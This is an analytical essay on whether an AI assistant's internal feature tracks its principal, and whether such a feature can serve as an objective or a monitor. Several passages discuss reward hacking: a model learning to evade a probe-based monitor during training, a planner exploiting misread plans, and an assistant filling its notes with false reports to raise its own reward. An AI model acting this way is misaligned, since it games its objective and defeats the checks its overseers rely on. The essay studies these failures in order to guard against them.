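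### Where theories of reference look for the answer

Philosophers have mostly asked this question about names. Applying their answers to a feature is an extra step, but each answer makes different evidence relevant.

On a description theory, a name refers to whoever fits the information that speakers associate with it. Frege distinguished a name's reference, the object itself, from its sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) cites Dummett's account of sense as a way to determine the reference. "Morning star" and "evening star" differ in sense but refer to the same object. On Searle's looser version, a name refers to whatever has most of the associated properties. A feature that represents a bundle of traits fits a description theory well. Internal tests could help identify the traits, and the researcher would then look for the person who has them.

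Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a counterexample in the style of the philosopher Saul Kripke. Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano therefore fits Gödel, yet when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. Similarly, the assistant's notes might wrongly credit the principal with a library that another architect designed, and contain little else. Under a simple description theory, the feature would refer to the other architect. It seems more natural to say that the notes are wrong about the principal. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), points out that modern defenders of description theories can reply, for example by changing the kind of description that counts.

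In Kripke's own account, who a name refers to depends on the history of its use. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the end of this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without being able to tell him from his colleague Gell-Mann. Each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did. A man who gives the name "Napoleon" to his pet aardvark because he likes the sound doesn't have that intention, so his use of the name isn't part of the chain.

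The chain of reference to a famous person runs through the training text, while the chain to the principal probably starts with whoever wrote the assistant's notes. Koch observes that a name a chatbot picks up from a user keeps its reference only within that chat, because most chatbots don't add prompts to their training data. Stored notes would extend the chain to every conversation that includes them.

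Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it, so its reference can change. In the impostor case, suppose the principal had sent 3,000 messages before the takeover and the impostor sends 10 a day. If every message counted equally, the impostor would become the dominant source after 300 days. Evans did not propose counting messages, but his view seems to imply a similar gradual shift. On Kripke's account, which traces the causal history of the name instead of the information, the feature would still refer to the principal.

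| Case | Best fit to the information | Start of the chain | Dominant source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twin appears in a photograph | The principal, if any stored fact is true only of her | The principal | The principal |
| An impostor takes over | The principal at first | The principal | The principal at first, later the impostor |
| Two colleagues have always shared a login | Possibly neither | Whoever the writer of the notes meant | Whoever supplied more, or neither |
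| A simulation writes | The principal, while its messages are true of her | The principal | The principal, through her old emails |
| Scheduled messages continue after her death | The principal | The principal | The principal |

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment bears most directly on the four-step argument. Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but its lakes hold a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about "water", yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Suppose the same assistant, with the same weights and notes, runs on both planets, and each copy serves the Maria Silva who lives there. Every patch gives the same result on both planets, but the feature refers to a different woman on each. If Putnam was right, we should expect internal tests not to show which woman the feature refers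 to.

### What training selected the feature to track

A fourth approach applies directly to internal states, so it does not need to be extended from names to features. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information was useful.

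The selection condition explains how a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not a mistake. Neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so a neuron that fires where there is no edge has misrepresented the scene. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning can give a language model's states such a function, because it rewards answers that are true of the world. If training had preserved a feature because it helped to identify the principal, the feature's response to her twin would be an error.

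But selection during training can leave the same ambiguity that testing does. If nobody else used the account during training, "the principal" and "the person using this account" fit every reward equally well as descriptions of what the feature tracks. If the model's information about the principal comes only from its notes, there is a further problem, because training did not select any feature for tracking her. The 2023 preprint suggests that learning from a prompt may give a state a function that lasts only while that prompt is in use.

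The preprint also rejects the idea that a network refers to whatever its internal structure matches, because such matches are too easy to find. For example, an assistant's internal map of who reports to whom in a Porto practice might fit a practice in Lisbon just as well.

### Whether the names in a model's output refer

Mandelkern and Linzen apply the historical account to language models. A model's training text is more than a set of strings, because people used the names in it to refer to things. They compare the model to Izzy, whose only contact with the world since birth has been a text screen. If Izzy writes that Peano proved incompleteness, most people would accept that the sentence is about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models belong to a community of speakers. They also accept that training on text from many communities could make a model's references indeterminate,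 which is a real risk for a name like Maria Silva.

Kripke required each speaker to intend to keep a name's reference, and it isn't obvious that a model intends anything. Koch replies that the intention matters only because it secures continuity, and that training secures it in a language model by building the model to use words as the training text does. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), calls this strategy needlessly controversial, and Koch has since defended it. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), deny that models belong to our speech communities but think the models' words can still refer. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also rejects the link to chains of human speakers, and derives meaning from the designers' intentions.

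Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that nothing in a model's output refers to anything, because reference needs intentions that models lack. They argue in part that a model has a single vector for "Muhammad", so if a famous boxer is the dominant source of that vector, the model is referring to the boxer even when it gives another Muhammad his credit score. This argument is too hasty, because later layers change a token's starting vector according to context, as they did for the two Georgias in the study by Sakata and colleagues.

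The English* argument is harder to answer, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, which is that weights alone do not determine meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen would agree and would look for what else determines it in the history of the text. The dispute also matters less for a person feature than it seems to. Even if all the optimists are right, their arguments establish only that "Maria Silva" can refer to someone, and the user still has to find out whom.

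### The pointers problem

The same difficulty arises in the other direction, from a person's concepts to the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth considers an AI that tries to satisfy a person's values. Those values depend on latent variables, which are things in the person's picture of the world that she infers instead of observing. For example, she wants her husband Rui to be happy, not just to look happy, but her observations don't settle whether he is, because he could smile while miserable. She may also care about a friend who went missing ten years ago and never learn what happened. Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world, as when somebody values the happiness of ghosts.

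The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's picture of the world correspond to, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's picture may make bad predictions, but if it uses a more accurate one, the person's variables may not be defined in it. Wentworth thinks some concepts do have a clear counterpart in the world. For example, "tree" picks out a pattern that even an alien could discover, because examining one tree gives information about others.

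A living person seems at least as easy to pick out as a tree, since she has one body and a continuous history. But for an assistant to serve the principal, its feature must correspond to her, and her concept of Rui must correspond to Rui himself. If the assistant connected her concept to Rui's messages instead, it might try to make the messages cheerful.

In an online exchange about AI alignment, one participant imagined an AI that models the world as quantum fields and learns to predict a philosopher's judgements. It makes no mistakes in training, but it might have been predicting the sound waves in one part of the room, or the contents of the computer memory that holds the philosopher's books. The wrong correspondence shows up only after the philosopher leaves, when the air and the memory are still there and the AI continues to predict them.

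Another participant objected that developers test a model on data kept out of training, that a human could always stay present, and that a model trained on so much English would probably learn humanlike concepts. The first participant replied that the held-out data come from the same source, so the philosopher and the sound waves occur together there too, and that no one can collect an absent philosopher's judgements.

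The objection about humanlike concepts is strong against the quantum fields example, which is deliberately extreme. It doesn't help with the impostor, because "the principal" and "whoever uses her account" are both ordinary human concepts. If the principal wrote every held-out message, those messages can't show which of the two the feature tracks. In this case, having someone else write messages from her account would separate them.

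### Ties that may be good enough

Two people rarely give a system the same inputs for long. The principal's twin has the same face but not her hardware security key. An impostor with her password may be unable to answer a call to her known phone number. Each added check rules out some people who would pass the others, although a thief who takes her phone may pass several checks at once.

Records can supply the history that internal tests lack. When the practice installs the assistant, someone can check the principal's passport, issue her a key and log both. Later entries can record a new surname or a replacement key. The log resembles the causal chain that Kripke describes between a person and later uses of her name, with the beginning documented.

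The tie to the principal might then belong to the whole system rather than the feature. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this question about AI agents, where the content could belong to the model, a planning module or all the software together. Suppose the login system checks the key and adds the line "user verified" to the prompt. The feature may track only that line, while the login system connects the line to the principal. This could work well for years, but anyone who could insert the line could pass as her. An experimenter should therefore add the line to a stranger's message and see how the feature responds.

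Rhee (2026) argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that people cannot inspect each other's private links to the world either. They judge whom a speaker means from how the speaker distinguishes cases, accepts corrections and picks out the same thing again. An experimenter can test how the assistant handles correction by telling it, after a real or staged intrusion, that an impostor wrote Tuesday's messages. If the assistant is tracking the principal, it should stop treating Tuesday's requests as hers, and the feature should be less active on the phrase "the person who wrote on Tuesday".

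### Changing the person behind the channel

A world-varying test changes who is actually writing, whereas most of the identity swaps change a text that describes people. The principal and a colleague agree to take part, and the practice switches off real payments. A coin toss decides who writes in each session and from which account, so that neither writer is consistently paired with a particular time or topic. Neither woman says who she is. The invented averages below are for a candidate feature that had already passed tests on written descriptions.

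| Who is writing | Principal's account | New account |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | 8 | 3 |
| The colleague | 7 | 2 |

Changing the writer changes the feature's value by an average of ((8 − 7) + (3 − 2)) / 2 = 1, while changing the account changes it by an average of ((8 − 3) + (7 − 2)) / 2 = 5, so the feature mostly tracks the account. This could have gone unnoticed in the earlier tests if every text about the principal had also included her address.

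Even the small effect of the writer needs to be checked against chance. The experimenter can pair sessions from the same account, one written by the principal and one by the colleague, and count how often the feature is higher for the principal. If the writer had no effect on the feature, it would be higher for the principal in all of ten pairs only once in 1,024 attempts. To test whether the model uses the feature, the experimenter can copy its value from the principal's session into the colleague's and ask the model whether the sender may approve an invoice.

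Another useful test is to have both women send the same prewritten message from the same account. The feature's value should then be the same for both, by the four-step argument. If it differs, the model is receiving some other information, such as the sending time or device name, and the feature may depend on that.

The same test can include sessions in which the simulation or the scheduled messages use the account. The first people to recruit are those most likely to be mistaken for the principal, including a sister who knows her habits and a colleague who has drafted emails for her. If the sister's sessions are indistinguishable from the principal's, more patching will not help, and the practice will need another way to tell them apart, such as the key or the phone call.

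## Whether a feature that passes can serve as an objective

If the practice runs all these tests and the candidate feature for Maria Silva passes, the assistant could use it to recognise her. Some researchers would go further and use such a feature to build the assistant's objective, which is what its training or planning aims at. An error in the feature would then affect what the assistant tries to achieve as well as whom it believes.

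### Choosing a goal from concepts the system already has

Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, proposed a simple three-step version in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) and called it "retarget the search".

1. Find the AI's internal concept for whatever it ought to pursue.
2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Set the goal of that process to the concept.

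The plan assumes natural abstraction, the hypothesis that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same concepts, which would give the AI a concept close to ours. It also assumes that a trained AI contains a general search process whose goal someone can change.

Training can leave a system with a goal its developers never intended, which researchers call the inner alignment problem. Writing the goal in directly would remove that problem, but the developers would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that developers would have to build the target from the AI's concepts, because it probably wouldn't already be one of them. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values".

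In an online exchange with Wentworth, another researcher suggested a related approach, in which developers point the AI at a human and have it help that person, without specifying human values. A person feature would specify whom to help, but not what counts as help. The approach is appealing because Maria Silva is one woman with one history, while her values cover everything from her family to the pitch of a roof, and she may not know some of them herself. She can also correct an assistant that has misunderstood her. Wentworth doubted that anyone could point an AI even at a person without a better theory of abstraction.

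Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, starts from a different kind of system. It has a world-model, which holds its concepts and predictions, and a separate value function, which scores its thoughts. Byrnes compares the plan to what happens when someone's greatest hero declares that the moon is wonderful. The fan may start to gaze at the moon, collect moon trading cards, volunteer as an astronaut and oppose any villain who wants to blow it up. Nobody taught her these plans. She attached a high value to one concept, and it spread to the thoughts that contained it. In a simplified form,

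value of a thought = w₁ × value of concept 1 + w₂ × value of concept 2 + …

where each weight w reflects how much of the thought is about that concept. Byrnes would find the network activity that goes with "human flourishing", give it a very high value, and let the system's earlier values fade. He described the outcome as very hard to predict, and the plan as the least bad one he knew.

Since 2024, both plans have shared a name, "goals selected from learned knowledge". The system first learns concepts by any method. Its developers then pause training and choose one of those concepts as its goal, instead of hoping that rewards will create the right one. A third plan of this kind is to tell a language-model agent its goal in words. The essay that introduced the name compares the approach to teaching an alien about kindness. An alien shown examples might learn charity instead, but someone who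 could read its mind could say "that!" when it thought of kindness. The essay recommends modest goals such as "do what I mean, and check with me", because nobody can fully know what a network's representations mean and further learning can change them.

Retargeting the search remains the last step in Wentworth and Lorell's end-of-2025 update to *The Plan*, but they spend most of their time on natural abstraction, which they see as the main bottleneck. Their standard example of a natural abstraction is a gas. After a short time, its energy, volume and number of particles contain everything useful for predicting its motion, whatever kind of mind makes the prediction. They don't yet know how to find such a summary for concepts in general. Byrnes wrote in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that plans like his have severe issues, which may or may not be solvable. He particularly dislikes how they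 clash with a system that keeps learning.

### From passing the tests to serving the person

The argument for using a tested feature as an objective is that the feature responds only to Maria Silva and the model relies on it, so a system that pursues a goal built from the feature will serve her. Causal tests can support the first two claims, but the conclusion needs four more premises.

1. The feature keeps tracking her when planning or training pushes hard for high readings.
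2. The objective concerns her wishes or instructions, and not her presence or the mention of her name.
3. The system plans about the world, and does not merely raise the feature's activation.
4. The system has a goal that someone can set.

An objective would also inherit any doubt about which woman in the world the feature refers to.

### A search for good plans also finds misread ones

Let the feature read each plan that the assistant considers and give a score for how well it serves Maria Silva. The feature is very good and misreads only one plan in 10,000. A planner that considers a million plans will then come across about

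1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

misread plans. If the assistant picked a plan at random, it would pick one of these only once in 10,000 attempts. But a planner picks the plan with the top score, and a misread plan may have a high score precisely because the feature has misread it.

To put a number on this, assume that a correctly read plan can score at most 10, and that 5% of misread plans score more than 10. The top plan is then certain to be a misread one whenever the search includes at least one of those high scorers. For a search of N independent plans, the probability is

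1 − (1 − 0.0001 × 0.05)ᴺ

| Plans considered | Expected number misread | Chance that the top plan is a misread one scoring above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 99.3% |

The feature is equally accurate in all three rows. Only the amount of searching changes, so a test result that is reassuring for a weak planner can be worthless for a strong one. Testing more plans helps, but slowly. By the earlier rule of 3/n, a researcher would need about 30,000 clean results to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000. The same confidence that the planner would misread fewer than one plan in a million on average would take three million clean results, and the tested plans would have to resemble those the planner generates.

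Errors that lower a plan's score do little harm, because they only make the planner miss a good plan. To reduce the harm from errors that raise a score, the planner could choose at random from its 10,000 best-scoring plans. Even if all 100 misread plans were among them, it would pick one only 1% of the time, though the average plan would be somewhat worse. A second, independent check that caught 99 of every 100 misread plans would leave about one among the million plans. Experiments on training give some evidence about how independent two such checks are.

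### What happens when a feature supplies the reward

Reinforcement learning has a model try many outputs and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Like the planner, it searches, but it also changes the network that contains the feature. A feature can therefore fail in two ways. Training may favour outputs for which the feature already gives wrong values, or it may alter the internal states until the feature no longer measures them correctly.

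In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small Qwen model on tasks with a loophole, a way to earn reward without doing what the designers wanted. In the main experiments, on coding problems, a probe read the model's internal state, and training penalized the model whenever the probe detected the loophole. Most runs learned to use the loophole anyway. Outputs that the probe already misclassified became common first, and the model's internal states shifted later.

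A probe's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it withstood training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random errors, and these matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate beforehand. Training cannot exploit random errors, because a monitor that misses the loophole once may catch it the next time. A person feature's errors would not be random in this sense, because it would misread the same plan every time.

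In the same study, when training made one AI judge less accurate, three judges not used in the training became less accurate too. The researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have avoided this, but it would be unwise to assume that a second check fails independently of the first.

How training uses a probe's reading strongly affects whether the model's internal states shift away from the probe. When Wong and colleagues dropped the flagged outputs instead of penalising them, the states did not shift in this way, but the model could still learn from outputs that the probe had missed from the start.

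The most encouraging result comes from *Features as Rewards*, in which Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to make fewer false claims. Probes found doubtful claims in the model's long answers, and the model then chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each one. Two further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores contributed to the reward. Both scoring probes read the internal states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text. The model in training could influence the copy only through what it wrote, so it could not earn a higher reward just by changing its own internal states.

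With the whole system running, false claims fell by 58%. Only part of this came from training on the reward. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing accounted for 35 of the 58 percentage points, the corrections themselves for 13, and the trained model's own improvement for 10. The trained model still made roughly 63 claims per answer, about as many as before, so it was not simply saying less.

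Prasad and colleagues then ran the reward probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy and found essentially the same success rates. The readings had therefore stayed valid, at least in the one training run they checked. They acknowledge that more optimisation might change this.

The training objective also affects whether a probe keeps working. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), a probe for toxic language remained useful after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but not after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that training on pairs rewards a model for keeping its internal representations of the two kinds of response distinct. New probes recovered high accuracy after training, so the model still contained the information even where the old probe could no longer detect it.

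| Study | How the feature entered training | Did the reading stay valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Penalty, read from the model in training | Often not |
| Wong and colleagues | Dropping flagged outputs | States did not shift, but existing errors remained |
| Prasad and colleagues | Reward, read from a frozen copy | Yes, in the run they checked |
| *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* | Training on preferred and rejected pairs | Largely |
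| *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* | Supervised fine-tuning | No, though a new probe worked |

These features all tracked general properties such as toxicity, not a specific person. Researchers can collect thousands of labelled examples of such properties and check the outputs afterwards. The results show that optimisation doesn't always make a feature's reading unreliable, but they give the practice no reason to expect that a feature for its founder would stay reliable without similar precautions.

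Prasad and colleagues work at Goodfire, which wants to use interpretability to guide training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company accepts that training against a probe in the obvious way fails, and that using interpretability for training may weaken it as an independent check. One remedy it suggests is to train with one set of techniques and test with another. In the case of Maria Silva's assistant, the researcher would search from scratch for a feature that tracks her, using a different method, and run the final identity swaps on that feature instead of the trained one.

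In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes argues that human brains already reward themselves based on internal readings, since people feel good when they believe a distant friend is happy. He says this works because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, so the reward changes what a person wants without directly rewriting the belief that triggered it. Language models lack this separation, so a reward can alter the states that the probe reads.

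Byrnes soon corrected this, noting that even with separate updates, the system will earn reward for a plan that happens to escape the detector, and will repeat it. Separate updates protect the feature from direct distortion, but they do not remove the 100 misread plans.

### A concept that splits as the system learns

The link between a feature and a person can also weaken for reasons other than optimisation. The "pointer resolution" objection is that a network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so a goal attached to that concept may later apply to several different things. For example, an eighteenth-century altruist might ask whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat them. People today would split that into separate questions about welfare and moral status, and the word "soul" doesn't determine which of them the altruist was asking.

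The assistant's concept of Maria Silva could split in the same way. While she runs the practice, helping her and helping her firm usually come to the same thing, and one direction might serve for both. Later she sells the firm, and the assistant learns to represent the woman along (1, 0) and the practice along (0, 1). The old direction lies halfway between them, at about (0.71, 0.71). Describe a plan by its benefit to each. One that helps her by 1 and leaves the firm alone scores

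0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 0 = 0.71

Another harms her by 1 and helps the firm by 3:

0.71 × (−1) + 0.71 × 3 = 1.42

A planner with the old objective would choose the second. No earlier test was wrong, because the two benefits had not yet come apart.

Byrnes raised this objection to his own plan. He wrote that as an AI learns, its concept of human flourishing may stop matching any coherent group of things. The AI would then somehow decide what it cares about, and the developers would have no control over how it decides. In 2025, his main complaint about the plan was still that it conflicts with continuous learning.

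One response, which Wentworth expected developers to use regularly, is to keep resetting the goal during training. In a more ambitious variant, developers build the target into every training step, so that the system's concept of it grows more precise as the system learns. But they must then be able to specify the target themselves.

The researcher who proposed pointing at a human was more relaxed, replying that no pointer will be perfect, but one that lets people correct the system may be good enough, and they can improve it as the system becomes more capable. This reply is stronger for a pointer to one living person than for a pointer to human flourishing, because Maria Silva can say whether she meant herself or the firm. But the assistant has to keep treating her as the person to ask. If its goal has drifted towards the firm, it may take its corrections from the new owner instead.

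### Her wishes, her presence and her name

Byrnes suggested finding the concept of human flourishing by recording which neurons become active when someone in a video says the words. He asked how anyone would know that this activity means human flourishing, rather than a person saying "human flourishing" or a person saying it in a video. He granted that this could go wrong and proposed studying the candidate neurons further before using them, for example by checking when they are active and what they connect to.

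Identity swaps can provide some of the evidence that a person feature could serve as an objective, but they test only whether the feature tracks who is involved. An objective must also specify what should happen to that person. A feature that tracked Maria Silva perfectly would be just as active when the assistant defied her as when it obeyed her.

Byrnes's formula for the value of a thought shows what could follow from using such a feature as an objective. Suppose the concept "Maria Silva" has a value of 10 and every other concept has a value of 0. The plan "post a tribute to Maria Silva on the website" is mostly about her, so suppose its weight on her is 0.7. The plan "hold the tiler's invoice, as she asked" is mostly about an invoice, so suppose its weight on her is 0.2. The tribute scores 7 and the invoice plan scores 2. Like the fan with the moon trading cards, the assistant would be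 devoted but not very useful, because it would favor the tribute over what she asked it to do.

To serve as an objective, a feature must track something like "Maria Silva's wishes come true", and checking that requires a further test. The experimenter can keep her in every scenario and vary what she asks for and what the assistant does.

| She asks the assistant to | The assistant | Feature for her | Feature for held invoices | Feature for her wishes coming true |
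|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold the invoice | holds it | active | active | active |
| hold the invoice | pays it | active | silent | silent |
| pay the invoice | holds it | active | active | silent |
| pay the invoice | pays it | active | silent | active |

Repeating the same four scenarios with the bookkeeper's requests would show whether the last feature responds to the principal's wishes or to anyone's. Patching would still be needed to show that the model uses the feature.

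Wishes and instructions can also conflict. Suppose the principal tells the assistant to pay an invoice that she doesn't know is fraudulent. Her instruction is to pay it, but she would probably want the assistant to ask her first. An objective built on instructions is easier to check, because a log records what she said. An objective built on her wishes would handle the fraud better but leaves the assistant more room to misjudge her. "Do what I mean, and check with me" is an attempt to combine the two.

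The concept "I am helping Maria Silva" may be hard to locate because of what Byrnes calls the first-person problem, which he raised about the similar goal of being helpful and open to correction. To find the right activity, developers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and its behaviour alone cannot show that it is sincere. The concept of other people's flourishing is easier to locate because an AI can learn about it by watching videos. Byrnes also thinks the target should be a single concept that is clearly grounded in everyday situations. By that standard, "what Maria Silva would want if she knew all the facts" would be a poor choice.

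### Changing the world or changing the reading

If a feature's activation is the objective, the easiest way to achieve it may be to raise the activation directly. For example, the assistant could fill its own notes with reports that Maria Silva is delighted.

Byrnes replies that the system judges a plan to deceive itself by its current values, as it does any other thought. Someone who loves the moon would not tape a paper circle to the ceiling and make herself believe it was the moon, because by her present standards that would do nothing for the moon. This argument is convincing if the system scores the outcome it predicts, but fails if it scores the reading it expects to get.

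score A = feature's present reading of the predicted outcome

score B = predicted future reading of the feature

For example, paying the right invoice might score 8 on both A and B. Filling the notes with false reports might score 50 on B but only 1 on A, because the assistant can foresee that Maria Silva would be no better off. Only a planner that uses B would then fill the notes.

A developer who builds a planner can choose score A. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear, because the reward depends on readings that actually occurred. If false notes raised those readings during training, the model would become more likely to write false notes, whether or not it had planned to. A frozen copy doesn't prevent this by itself, since its readings still depend on the text the model gives it. Prasad and colleagues multiplied their probe's score by separate judgements of whether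 the text was legible and on topic, which should reduce the reward for empty text.

One critic of Byrnes's plan objected that humans fail in this way all the time. People who value peace in their group often settle for the absence of open conflict, and someone who can't tell a real smile from a pained one will come to care about smiles. Byrnes accepts that failures like the first can happen, both in humans and in an AI built to his plan, but he insists that it is possible to value the actual moon even without seeing it. Both points seem right. Score A protects against deliberate self-deception, but it can be no better than the feature. If the feature also responds to mentions of Maria Silva, a plan to mention her constantly will also do well on score A, and the assistant will carry it out without deceiving itself.

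### Whether the system has a goal to set

Wentworth's last step needs a search process whose goal can be replaced, and critics of the post doubted that trained systems will contain one. One commenter argued that searching is slow compared with good rules of thumb, so training will favour the rules. A system might compare ten plans or a million, but its skill would lie mostly in generating them, and after the goal was changed it would still generate plans suited to the old goal.

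Another gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible moves. Much of its strength comes from judging which positions are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those judgements and its table of solved endgames would be useless, so it would still search, but badly.

Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls, is a useful guide whichever exit one wants to reach. He also gave an example from work, a colleague who had organised housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad before Christmas and settled neighbours' complaints about a party, which means that something in that person's mind must accept new goals.

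The first commenter eventually agreed that a system could set itself smaller problems as it went, with developers replacing only the outermost goal. He still expected real systems to depend more on the domains they were trained on.

The example of human jobs supports the idea of a replaceable task much better than the idea of a replaceable ultimate goal. People take on tasks for ten minutes or ten years, but they also have other commitments, and they stop when a task conflicts with them. A critic of the whole plan imagined editing a human so that she would devote her life to one theorem, print the proof on every planet and then destroy all intelligent life. No small edit seems likely to achieve this, because a person's values are spread over habits, principles and relationships.

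For an assistant, a replaceable task may be enough. A language-model agent can take such a task from its prompt, for example "act for Maria Silva, who founded this practice". This easily satisfies the premise, but it makes the words the objective instead of the feature. The feature then becomes a way to check whether the model interprets those words as intended.

### Using the feature only to raise an alarm

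The requirements for using a feature as a monitor are much weaker. A monitor doesn't need a goal slot or a representation of the principal's wishes, and nothing in the system pushes for high readings. If the feature misreads one message in 10,000 and the practice receives 200 a day, it will err about once every 50 days. The planner encountered 100 errors in a single search and selected for the one with the highest reading. An intruder can also search for messages that the feature misreads, so a monitor still faces some of this pressure, but an intruder who has to send each attempt can't easily try a million.

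Monitors of this kind already exist for other properties. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes two probes that read sparse-autoencoder latents just before an AI agent acts. One predicts whether the agent needs a tool, such as a search engine or a payment system, and the other predicts whether the next action is low, medium or high risk. Ablating individual latents can then show which ones the predictions depend on.

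The detector in the study by Prasad and colleagues is useful as a monitor despite its errors. On the trained model's own text, 85% to 88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% to 61% of all false claims. That is valuable when the alternative is to catch none. If the same detector were used as an objective, it would leave about four in ten false claims unpenalized, and a system trained hard against it could learn to make the kind it misses.

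A commenter on Wentworth's post made a similar comparison between research strategies, saying that several other safety methods benefit somewhat from weak interpretability tools, while retargeting the search gets almost no benefit until the tools are very good. A person feature with a modest record could already be used in the practice. When a request for payment arrives from Maria Silva's account and the feature's activation is unusually low, the assistant can hold the payment and phone her, which would take a minute of her time if the alarm were false.
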